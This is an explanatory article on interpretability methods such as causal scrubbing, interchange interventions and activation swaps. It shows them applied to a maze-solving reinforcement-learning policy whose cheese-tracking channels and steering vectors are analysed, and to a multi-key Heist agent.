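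In their example, the hypothesis is that one part of a network checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, another part does the same for the second number, and a later part checks whether either number passed. Suppose one input starts with 5 and 6 and another starts with 8 and 0. Since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, the first part's activations should be interchangeable between the two inputs. Parts that the hypothesis leaves out can take their activations from any input.

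The algorithm picks a random reference input and works backwards from the output. For each part that feeds into the output, it draws a new input that agrees with the reference on whatever that part is supposed to represent. This new input becomes the reference for the parts further back, and the process repeats until it reaches the input layer. For parts that supposedly don't matter, the algorithm draws an input at random. One run can therefore combine pieces of many inputs.

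To score a hypothesis, Chan and colleagues compare the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are, before and after scrubbing:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers among the inputs. A hypothesis that fully explains the network's performance scores 100%.

For the mouse, the hypothesis might be that it finds the cheese because h1 carries the side the cheese is on, and that h2 doesn't matter. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of going towards the cheese. It is 0.170 for the original policy, 1.170 with shuffled answers and 0.149 after scrubbing, so the hypothesis recovers 102% of the loss. The figure is above 100% because the scrubbed policy does better than the original. Wall colour normally pushes the action the same way through h1 and h2, but scrubbing draws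 a separate wall colour for each, so their effects sometimes cancel out.

The hypothesis explains how the mouse finds the cheese, but not the mouse's exact action probabilities. When the base has the cheese on the right and red walls, scrubbing changes those probabilities by 0.083 on average. Chan and colleagues warn that a false hypothesis can pass if scrubbing happens to break the correlations that would have exposed it, and they recommend having someone actively look for such failures. They score average loss rather than the full output. *Causal scrubbing*, the online appendix to their work, explains that matching the full output would mean explaining the network's noise as well. Someone studying how a policy chooses may want to explain those departures from good performance, and total variation distance would then be the better score.

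The researcher must also decide whether several components should share a source. Taking all eleven cheese channels from one maze keeps them consistent, while using a separate maze for each channel breaks correlations between them. Chan and colleagues regard these as tests of slightly different hypotheses. Using separate mazes tests the more specific one, because it permits more swaps.

Researchers tried the method on a small network that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. Their broad account of how the network worked held up well, but some of their more detailed claims about how it represented information did not.

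### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing uses the simple explanation only to choose which inputs to swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a framework in which the researcher intervenes on the explanation too. They treat both the network and the explanation as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that determines each one from the others. The explanation is a short algorithm with variables such as "the side the cheese is on". A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is a faithful simplification if, for every input x and every intervention i that has a translation,

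τ( network(x) with i ) = algorithm(τ(x)) with τ(i)

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) explains that intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms should give the same outcome as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

Researchers usually check this with an interchange intervention, like the earlier swap of the carried 1 between two sums. They make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. Suppose the algorithm is "go to the side the cheese is on", and the cheese is on the right in the base and on the left in the source. After the interchange, the algorithm's answer is "left". Swapping h1 also makes the network favour left, as it should if h1 holds the same variable.

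Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of base and source pairs (b, s) on which the two answers match:

IIA = E_(b,s) [ 1( network's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap ) ]

In the two-activation network, h1 scores 100% and h2 scores 50%. Swapping h2 never changes the favoured action, so the answers match only when the base and source have the cheese on the same side.

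The interchange test is stricter than comparing D_same with D_diff, because the behaviour has to change in the predicted way. A channel that made the mouse stand still whenever it disagreed with the other cheese channels would have a low D_same and a high D_diff, but it would fail the interchange test because the mouse wouldn't go to the source's cheese. The test is also more lenient in one way, because accuracy counts only final answers, so h1 gets a perfect score despite the wall colour mixed into it. *PLOT* (2026) treats a high score as support for the proposed match on the pairs tested, not as proof that the algorithm is an exact simplification.

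An interchange intervention sets a component only to states that some input produces, while a steering vector can push it into states that never occur. Geiger and colleagues give the extreme case of activations that are identical on every input. Swapping these activations between inputs would change nothing, but adding a steering vector to them might still change the network's behaviour. That would be a way to control the network, but not evidence of how it normally decides.

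### Learning which directions to swap

An interchange can fail simply because the researcher swapped the wrong unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of two neurons, adds those values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive.

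With inputs (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. With (1, 1), they hold 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first neuron's 0.60 into the run on (0, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". It should have changed to "true" if that neuron represented the first input. Rotating the neuron values back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates, each equal to one of the inputs. Copying the first coordinate from the (1, 1) run and then reapplying the rotation gives 0.08, so the answer changes to "true".

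Distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap. Let Q be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The layer's new activations are

h* = h(b) + Q Qᵀ ( h(s) − h(b) )

h(b) and h(s) are the layer's activations on the base and the source. The formula replaces the base's components along the k directions with the source's and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. Gradient descent then adjusts Q, with the network's weights fixed, to make the network's output after the swap match the algorithm's answer.

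In the cheese example, h1 − 0.2h2 equals c exactly, so the direction with weights (1, −0.2) carries no information about wall colour. Swapping along this direction changes P(right) by 0 for same-cheese sources and by 0.628 for different-cheese ones. This removes the 0.028 leak left by swapping h1 alone. But swapping h1 already gave perfect interchange accuracy, so training for accuracy alone might not find the cleaner direction.

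Geiger and colleagues originally learned a rotation of the whole layer and swapped the first k coordinates. *RAVEL* (2024) learns only the k directions it needs, which takes less compute. The researcher has to choose k in both methods, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns it too.

The first test used a small network that takes two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In the best setting, learned directions in the first layer matched this algorithm with 100% accuracy, while a search through groups of neurons reached 60%, where chance was about 50%. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the training examples, so they may be optimistic. For an algorithm that instead stored the identity of the first object, learned directions did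 not score above 55% in any setting.

A second test, on the language model BERT, shows why a perfect score may need checking. The researchers found directions that seemed to encode, with 100% accuracy, whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then split these directions into two groups, which encoded the identities of the two words with up to 98% accuracy. The model had stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. A component that seems to represent "the cheese is to the right of the mouse" might likewise store the two locations separately.

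Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks whose answers were no better than chance. It failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. A researcher should therefore test learned directions on new pairs and repeat the search on an untrained network of the same size. Even then, the directions can mislead a researcher trying to attribute a decision to one component.

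### What to put in the component's place

The same-feature test needs activations from real inputs. The researcher can also replace a component's activations with zeros, their average, or a chosen constant to find out how much the component matters overall.

Zero is often an arbitrary replacement value. In the cheese example, setting h1 to 0 lowers P(right) from 0.948 to 0.622. Suppose the network instead stored h1 + 5 and the next layer subtracted the 5. The policy would be the same, but setting the stored number to 0 would lower P(right) to less than 0.001. Mean ablation gives 0.622 in both versions. However, the average may be a value that never occurs. In this example, no input gives h1 its average of 0, which is halfway between its values for cheese on the left and on the right.

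Chan and colleagues prefer resampling for this reason, and because replacing values with zeros or averages removes variation that the network may rely on. They imagine a network trained with dropout, which randomly sets parts to zero. The network normally uses part 2, but switches to part 3 when part 2 is zero. If part 2's average is also zero, both zero and mean ablation cause this switch, and part 2 appears not to matter. Resampling gives part 2 a misleading nonzero value, so the network keeps using it and performance drops.

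Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that misleading information is a reason not to use resampling when measuring importance. Replacing activations can do damage by deleting information the network needs. It can also do damage by what they call spoofing, where the replacement makes the network treat the input as a different one, or puts it in a contradictory state. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they use the constant that does the least harm:

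a* = argmin_a E_x [ L( π(· | x; a), π(· | x) ) ]

L is the loss of the altered network's output relative to the original output. No replacement drawn independently of the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant, a*, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its average loss is a weighted average of theirs. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the average. Mueller and colleagues use a similar method to replace the missing parts of a circuit, but they minimise the model's loss on the task instead of L.

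Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical sentence with different names. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the counterfactual ranking. It also shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method, for the median component.

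| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled from a random input | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For a typical component, more than four-fifths of the damage from resampling came from spoofing, so resampling is a poor measure of how much the network depends on the component's information. But spoofing is useful in the same-feature test, because the researcher wants to know whether the mouse will act as though the cheese were somewhere else. Substituting a constant can't show this, because a constant carries no information about any particular cheese square.

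Counterfactual sources suit the different-cheese condition well. If the source is the same maze with the cheese moved and nothing else changed, only the cheese can explain the change in output. In the two-activation example, replacing h1 with its value from such a source changes P(right) by 0.698. Such a source doesn't work for the same-cheese condition, which has to vary the walls to show whether the component also responds to them.

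### Measuring scope

Like coverage, D_diff doesn't show where the effects occur. In a corridor, the mouse usually has only one sensible way to go, whatever values the cheese channels hold. Mini and colleagues therefore also measured flips at "decision squares", where the route to the cheese and the route to the top right corner separate. A researcher can also report D_same and D_diff separately for junctions and corridors, or by distance from the cheese. Squares in the same maze share walls and cheese, so the reliability of the result depends more on the number of mazes than on the number of squares.

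To measure scope across actions, the researcher can average the change for each action separately, keeping its sign:

Δ_a = E[ π(a | x; h(x′)) − π(a | x) ]

These changes in probability always sum to zero, which can make a component seem to affect more actions than it directly does. For the mouse whose scores are 2 for "up", 1 for "right" and 0 for the other three actions, a swap that raises the score for "right" from 1 to 3 lowers the probability of going up from 56% to 24%, although the component didn't change the score for "up". Comparing the scores themselves shows which actions the component affects directly. Positive and negative changes can also cancel when averaged, for instance if a channel raises the score for "right" in half of the mazes and lowers it in the other half, so it helps to report the average size of the change as well.

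Small changes at individual steps can add up over a rollout, or one changed step at a junction can decide where the mouse ends up. Mini and colleagues measure the effect on a whole route with the normalised path probability:

P_path = ( π(a_0 | s_0) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}) )^(1/t)

The mazes have no loops, so each square has exactly one shortest path to it. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the t actions a_i along that path, each taken at its position s_i, and takes the t-th root so that long and short paths are comparable. A path can score high even if the mouse usually strays from it. If the mouse takes each of ten steps with probability 0.9, the score is 0.9, but it completes the path without a detour only 35% of the time. The researcher should also run the policy and count how often the mouse arrives.

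In those runs, the researcher has to choose when to intervene. Swapping the component at every step shows its total influence on the rollout, while swapping it at only one step shows how long the effect lasts. In the maze network, which has no memory, a single swap can affect later actions only by moving the mouse to a different square. In an agent with memory, such as DreamerV3, the effect can also persist in the internal state. Policies often sample their actions, so two rollouts can diverge without any intervention. To separate the effect of the swap from chance, the researcher can use the same random numbers in both rollouts or average over many rollouts.

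Some changes in action also affect the total reward more than others. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a method that adds a small random shift to each action throughout an episode, records the total reward, and then finds which aspects of the states and actions affect it most. This can show whether the actions that a network component changes affect the reward, but it can't show which components respond to a feature because it doesn't intervene on them.

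## What did the test show in a maze-solving network?

Mini and colleagues applied the resampling test to the fifth of 15 maze networks trained by Langosco and colleagues. The networks differed in where the cheese could be during training. For the nth network, it was on a random free square in the n-by-n area at the top right of the maze. The fifth network, which has 3.5 million parameters, therefore had to learn something about the cheese itself, because a mouse that only went to the corner would often have missed the reward. Turner, who supervised the project, later found that the first network, whose cheese was always in the corner, never goes out of its way for cheese.

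The mazes range from 3-by-3 to 25-by-25 squares. Smaller mazes are centered in the picture, with walls filling the space around them. The mouse always starts at the bottom left.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top right corner. In a few mazes it does neither and settles short of the corner. Mini and colleagues wanted to know whether they could predict the choice from the maze's layout. They ran the policy in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training area and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

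They then fitted a logistic regression with three distances:

P(cheese) = sigmoid(b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃)

Here d₁ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, d₂ is the straight-line distance between the same two squares, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square. On mazes not used for fitting, the regression was right 82.4% of the time. All three coefficients were negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

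The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping either of the other two features lowered it by less than one percentage point. Mini and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes. In one, the mouse detours four squares to reach cheese near the top right, while in the other it passes up cheese two squares away near the start.

The straight-line distance to the cheese is the most surprising of the three. Training discounts later rewards, so the best policy would depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not on how close it looks in the picture. Mini and colleagues infer that nearby cheese attracts the mouse partly because it is visually close. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two distances. The straight-line distance and the number of steps to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard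 to separate. When they repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, the coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The other two coefficients were negative in all 13. The network may also be using straight-line distance as a rough estimate of the number of steps.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues different goals in different contexts. The regression alone can't establish this, because a policy with one fixed rule for trading off distances would be just as predictable. They had to look inside the network to learn more.

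### Eleven channels picked by eye

Researchers moved the cheese around a maze and watched how the activations changed in each of the 128 channels halfway through the network. In 11 of them, including channel 55, the positive activations visibly moved with the cheese.

Picking channels by eye provides no cut-off for which ones to include, and it can miss a channel that represents the cheese less visibly, such as through a faint pattern across the whole grid.

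The architecture limits what these channels can contain, because each activation at this layer depends on only part of the picture. Cheese in the middle can affect at most 100 of a channel's 256 activations, and cheese in the top left corner at most 25. So in a large maze, the activation at the cheese's position can't depend on a mouse on the far side. The channels can hold the location of the cheese, but in such a maze, later layers have to compute whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner.

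### What the swaps changed

In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of all 11 channels with those from another maze and checked whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese on a different square, and in 11% when the cheese was on the same square.

The gap is good evidence that these channels influence the mouse mainly through the location of the cheese. The first figure might be no higher than 40% for several reasons. The new cheese location may lie in the direction the mouse was already going, or be so far from the corner that the mouse would ignore real cheese there. In most examples where the replacement activations came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse went to the top right instead. The activations of the other 117 channels also still come from the original maze and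 may carry some information about its cheese.

The second measurement was less favourable. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square, and repeated the swaps with 11 channels chosen at random from the rest of the layer.

| Channels replaced | Other maze has cheese on the same square | Other maze is random |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
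| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's location mattered for the cheese-tracking channels and made almost no difference for the random ones. But if the 11 cheese-tracking channels depended only on the cheese's location, the 0.88% for swaps that kept the cheese in place should have been close to zero, and it was higher than either figure for the random channels. These swaps had 70% as much effect as random swaps, compared with 28% when the measure was the most probable action at decision squares.

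The two measurements differ partly because they cover different sets of squares. Most free squares are in corridors, where no swap is likely to change much, so averaging over all free squares mixes many tiny shifts with a few large ones at forks. Mini and colleagues similarly note that the average doesn't show whether a change is spread over the maze or concentrated in a few pivotal places.

To check whether they had picked unusually influential channels, Mini and colleagues compared channel 55 with channel 52, which they had chosen at random. They report changes of 0.18% and 0.31% for channel 55 in the two conditions, and 0.06% in both for channel 52. A single random channel is weak evidence. Influence alone also can't explain the change in the same-cheese condition, because a channel that depended only on the cheese would score zero there however influential it was. Either the channels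 carry some other information that the policy uses, or the policy reacts to the unnatural mixture of activations from two mazes.

It is also unclear which procedure the test used. The blog post describes taking all 11 channels from one maze, while the steps listed in the paper take each channel from its own maze. With separate mazes, the random condition would give the later layers up to 11 conflicting cheese locations. The mouse might respond less to these than to one consistent location, which would shrink the gap between the conditions.

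### Moving the target by hand

If later layers get the cheese's location from channel 55, writing a false location into it should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues tested this by clamping one activation in the channel, out of 32,768 in the layer, at +5.5. The mouse often went towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They got the same result when they also set every other activation in the channel to −0.2, so the policy seems to rely on the positive peak and make little use of the pattern around it.

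Real cheese produces activations of about 0.6 in channel 55, so +5.5 is about nine times the usual size. Mini and colleagues chose this value by trying different ones on one maze. Because the value is so far above normal, the result is better evidence that the channel can steer the mouse than of how the network normally decides.

To measure how well clamping worked, the researchers removed the cheese from each maze, targeted every free square in turn, and calculated the normalised path probability of the direct route to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they clamped channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they clamped one activation in each of the 11 channels at +1.0. At those probabilities per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a detour only about 1% and 3% of the time, respectively.

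Some squares were much easier targets than others. With seven of the channels clamped, the path probability was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the start to the top right corner, but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from that route. Clamping still made the mouse more likely to reach distant squares. The mouse ignored many false cheese locations in the same parts of the maze where it tends to ignore real cheese.

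Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the clamping methods. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms beyond the 11 channels. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation could be that one oversized activation poorly imitates the effect of real cheese, which changes a whole patch of activations by natural amounts. Swapping in all 11 channels from a maze with real cheese on the target square and measuring the path probability would help separate the two explanations.

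Clamping channel 88 had much the same effect as clamping channel 55, but channel 42 seemed to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues also controlled the mouse with a steering vector that covered all 128 channels. They computed this cheese vector, v, with the mouse at its starting square, by subtracting the layer's activations on a maze without cheese from its activations on the same maze with cheese. They then added a multiple α of v to the layer's activations wherever the mouse went.

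With α = −1, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect didn't come from disturbing the layer in general.

At the starting square, the result is true by construction, because subtracting v gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. Once the mouse moves, subtracting v is no longer guaranteed to cancel the cheese's effect exactly. It may still work because the layer's activations are local. When the mouse is far from the cheese, moving it a few squares doesn't change the activations around the cheese, so subtracting v removes the cheese's effect there as well as it did at the start. When the mouse is closer, its effect on the activations overlaps with that of the cheese, and the cancellation is less exact.

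Mini and colleagues first thought the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but α = +1 had almost no effect. They then considered whether it represents cheese at one particular place. In that case, subtracting it would hide the cheese there, and adding it would be redundant because the network already registers the cheese.

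If this second idea is right, a cheese vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in the same place. A vector from one maze made the mouse ignore the cheese in a different maze with cheese on the same square, and vectors often worked when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A vector from a maze with the cheese elsewhere had no effect. In several mazes, subtracting the vector also led to almost the same action probabilities as removing the cheese from the image. In a few mazes it didn't, so hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete description of what the subtraction does.

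### The top-right vector

Turner then looked for a vector that would draw the mouse to the top-right corner. Peli Grietzer, a teammate, had noticed that the mouse was more attracted to the top right when it could get closer to the corner of the picture. So Turner opened a path to that corner in one maze and subtracted the activations on the original maze from those on the altered one. Turner had given this first attempt a 30% chance of working.

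Adding the top-right vector sent the mouse to the corner in several mazes where it would otherwise have stopped short. Subtracting it had almost no effect. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. The top-right vector ruined the policy when applied at 20 times its normal strength.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the policy tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises that priority. But the two mazes used to calculate the vector differ in their walls, so the vector may make later layers respond as though there were an open path at a particular place. One of Turner's transfers between mazes fits this second reading. A top-right vector from a 3-by-3 maze drew the mouse to the middle of a much larger maze. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, so the top right of a 3-by-3 maze is near the middle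 of the larger one. A vector that raised the corner's priority should have sent the mouse to the top-right corner of the larger maze.

### A goal, or a belief about the cheese?

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of a goal representation, and their blog post calls channel 55 part of the agent's cheese-seeking motivation. A reader objected that the channel might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. When the cheese moves, that belief should change while the agent's desire for cheese stays the same. Editing the channel would then be like telling someone that their keys are in the kitchen, which changes where they go but not what they want.

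Mini and colleagues replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target normally set by the cheese's position. By that definition, changing where the network registers the cheese is one way to change the motivation. They added that any motivation in a network must eventually reduce to simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own. They also argued that different cheese channels seem to feed computations that favour the cheese under slightly different conditions, so each channel is a way to influence a slightly different tendency.

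The reader accepted that motivation has to reduce to simpler operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. Such an agent might make complicated plans, and its response to a false belief would be hard to predict. Mini and colleagues agreed, and said they were more interested in how training forms motivations than in this method of control.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions, although much of the disagreement is about words. Changing a belief about the cheese should move the mouse's target without changing how strongly cheese attracts it. Changing a goal should make the mouse more or less willing to pursue cheese wherever the cheese is. So far, the results fit the belief description better. The cheese vector works only for cheese near one location, and adding it doesn't make the mouse more attracted to cheese. Clamping channel 55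 moves the target, but the mouse still neglects targets far from the corner.

The resampling test can't distinguish between the two descriptions, because both predict that swapping the channels between mazes with cheese on the same square will change little. A better test would look for a later component that makes the mouse favour cheese over the corner in every maze without changing where the network represents the cheese. Another reader suggested repeating the cheese subtraction at every layer. Applied to the pixels, the subtraction deletes the cheese from the picture. The layer at which it stops working might be where the network has begun to use the cheese's location to choose a route.

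### Where the cheese and the corner merge

In July 2023, another researcher examined the last convolutional layer of the same network to find out why the mouse sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese. They compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, which determined whether the mouse had to go up or right to reach the cheese. Channel 121 changed a great deal between the two. In these mazes and rotated copies of them, its activations summed to more than 35 when the route to the cheese led up and to less than 11 when it led elsewhere.

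In mazes with the cheese in the training area, when the total at the decision square was above 30, the cheese was almost always up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time after a high total, but that was usually the way to the corner. Channel 73 behaved similarly for moves to the right. When its total was high and the cheese was outside the training area, the mouse went right in 98% of cases. The cheese was in that direction in 33% of cases, and the corner in the other 65%.

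To test whether channel 121 affects the mouse, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40% with the original policy. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. It is weaker evidence that the channel causes the misgeneralization, because going up rarely helps when the cheese is at the bottom, so anything that discouraged upward moves would probably have improved the result. Other channels also contribute. When the researcher set 16 channels that looked important to zero in one maze, many action probabilities changed, but the mouse still went to the cheese.

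By the last convolutional layer, the network seems to have combined the route to the cheese and the route to the corner. The idea that channel 121 responds when the cheese is up from the current position fits well only in the training mazes. It fits both sets of mazes to say that the channel responds when the policy's favoured route leads up, but that is close to describing the action. It would be more useful to study what happens between the middle of the network, where some channels follow the cheese, and the last convolutional layer, where a single channel can respond to either destination.

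### One goal or several?

The project grew out of shard theory, a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Turner. According to the theory, reinforcement learning produces agents with many "shards", computations that influence decisions in particular situations because they led to reward in similar situations before. A cheese shard might become active near cheese, and a corner shard near the top right. The theory predicts that an agent will have several context-dependent goals rather than a single goal that it pursues everywhere.

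Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, wanted to record what people expected before they saw the results. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner asked readers to divide their confidence between a single goal that the network plans towards, several goals active in different contexts, and something stranger. Turner also promised that the team would publish its results however they turned out and share its own predictions later.

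Four readers who posted numbers put the probability that the mouse had a single goal at 10% or less. One of them had already discussed the results with the team. Three of the four also put the probability that it had several goals at between 20% and 60%. Since even the sceptics had mostly ruled out a single goal, finding that the mouse lacked one did little to favour shard theory over its rivals.

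Two readers made more specific predictions, giving chances of 10% and 35% that a hand edit to at most 0.01% of the activations could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations. A third gave a 15% chance to a stricter version, in which the edit had to work in at least three-quarters of mazes. The clamping experiment changed 0.003% of the layer's activations and often redirected the mouse, which fits the looser version. The published averages don't show whether the edit met the stricter version, because they don't give the share of mazes in which it worked.

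Based on shard theory, Turner had also expected straight-line distance to the cheese to matter after accounting for the number of steps. The regression supported this for the main network, though less clearly for the others. Before trying the cheese vector on the other 14 networks, Turner gave an 80% chance that it would work on at least seven. By Turner's own reading of the plots, it worked on 13, although one was ambiguous because its mouse rarely went for the cheese. So the method doesn't depend on a quirk of the fifth network, but all 15 share an architecture and training method.

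A critic of the project suggested that the apparent mixture of goals came from narrow training, and that a network trained with cheese in more varied places would almost always go to the cheese. Turner replied that even the fifteenth network, which had trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 area, sometimes went to the top right. That area covers many of the mazes completely, so a somewhat wider range of locations isn't enough to remove this behavior. Placing the cheese uniformly in mazes of every size might still remove it.

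Shard theory has no agreed procedure for finding a shard in a network, so it is also hard to say what would count against the theory here. The 11 cheese-tracking channels could be part of a cheese shard, or they could carry information that any shard can use. Channel 121 is even harder to classify, since it pushes the mouse up towards the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

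## Do separate goals get separate parts?

The mazes that Mini and colleagues studied held only one object to collect. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends their work to an agent that collects several. The agent plays Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze, in which up to three locks block its way to a gem. In a level with all three locks, it has to collect the blue key first, then the green, then the red.

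The Cape Town researcher found that the objects mostly share channels from the second stage of the network onwards, rather than each having its own group, as the cheese-tracking channels might suggest.

The network has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the maze network, followed by fully connected layers, which combine information from the whole picture. The researcher chose the smaller design so there would be fewer layers to analyse. The network learned the game only with an unlimited supply of generated levels, rather than the usual 200 to 500, and training lasted about 800 million time steps.

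### Four identical runs

The first experiment used a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base. The policy walked through it once. At every step, the researcher made four versions of the picture, with the blue key, green key, red key or gem at the end of the same arm. The walls and the agent's position were identical in all four, so only the object could explain a difference in the activations. For each channel c, object e and time step t, the researcher recorded the average activation over the N positions of the grid:

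m_c(e, t) = (1/N) Σ_p h_{c,p}(x_t with object e)

The same channels were active in all four versions. If each object had a separate channel, a channel would be active in one version and inactive in the other three. Over the course of a run, the average activations in the four versions rose and fell together, at different levels. Their correlation averaged 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a.

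These correlations are weaker evidence of sharing than they look. The agent takes the same steps in all four runs, so any activation that depends on its position changes in the same way each time. Suppose a channel's average goes 10, 11, 12 as the agent walks, and only the blue key changes it, adding 1. The blue run gives 11, 12, 13 and the others give 10, 11, 12. The correlation is perfect, even though the channel responds only to the blue key. Better evidence of sharing is that the channels with the largest differences had different levels for different objects.

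The levels could also reflect what the object looks like rather than its role as the target. In the T-shaped maze, the object at the end of the arm is the only thing to collect, so its colour and its role change together.

### Sweeping the strength of a layer

If the strength of a layer's activations determines which object the agent goes for, changing the strength should change the choice. The researcher tested this with sweeps. A sweep repeats an intervention with a range of numbers and records the decision at each one, which shows where the behaviour switches and where it breaks down. In these sweeps, the researcher added the same number δ to every activation in a layer:

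h′ = h + δ

The test maze was a cross with no locks and one object in each arm, so the agent could walk straight to any of them. Each object's position within its arm varied at random between trials.

With no offset, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials, although it needed no keys to reach the gem. It evidently still followed the order it had learned in training when the locks were gone. Adding 4.8 to every activation in conv4a made it take the green key first in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. At extreme offsets, the agent more often collected nothing, but it could still navigate. Other steering methods, including vectors meant to draw the agent towards or away from a particular object, were far less precise.

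A uniform offset carries no information about where the green key is, so the network may have located that key as usual and then steered the agent to it instead of the blue one. That would be closer to changing a goal than the edit to channel 55 of the maze network, which wrote in a false cheese location. But if each object stayed in the same arm throughout the sweep, the offset might have made the agent favour a different arm. Repeating the sweep with the objects shuffled across the arms would test this. The offset also shifts a whole layer, so it doesn't show which component makes the choice.

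A small example shows how one shared quantity can select between goals. Let m be the shift in a layer's average activation from its usual level, and suppose that later layers give each key a score:

blue = 0, green = m − 4, red = −m − 5

The agent goes for the key with the highest score. It chooses blue while m is between −5 and 4, green above that range and red below it, which resembles the result in conv4a. But if m never leaves that range in ordinary play, the network doesn't normally use m to switch between keys, even though changing m in the sweep has that effect.

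The other layers complicate the idea that strength encodes the goal. In conv2a, an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 made the agent take the red key first in 75% of trials, whereas in conv4a the agent favoured red only with a negative offset. At +0.4, the agent went for the gem in 12% of trials. The researcher acknowledges that it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object. Choosing the best offset from a sweep also tends to overstate the effect, so the peak figures would be more convincing if measured again on new mazes.

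The best offset in the first layer, conv1a, sent the agent to the gem in 50% of trials, the highest rate for any layer. The best offset in conv4a did so in only 3%. The researcher suggests that an early intervention bypasses the learned order because it acts before the network has combined its information about the objects. Another possibility is that shifting the first layer, which works directly on the colours in the picture, makes later layers process one object as another.

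### Places still to visit

To find out why strength and target go together, the researcher followed the activations through whole episodes. In the channels that varied most, the average activation jumped each time the agent collected something. In channel 18 of conv4a, activations were strongly negative along the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go. When the agent collected an object, the activations around that object rose to nearly zero. Over one episode, the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

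The researcher calls this spatial gating and uses it to explain the sweeps. Adding a positive number to the layer makes it resemble a later stage of the game, when the agent already has the blue key and should go for the green one. The size of the offset is plausible, since 4.8 is less than half of the rise in channel 18 over an episode. But ordinary play raises the activations in one region after another, while the offset raises them everywhere at once. The explanation also doesn't cover the negative offset, which should make the layer resemble an earlier stage and keep the agent going for the blue key. The researcher suspects the signal somehow wraps around to the red key. The example with three scores produces the same switch without wrapping, because the score for red rises as m falls.

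In a more direct test, the researcher clamped activations to zero in three of the cross maze's four arms. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the remaining arm every time. When the researcher shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the clamped arms.

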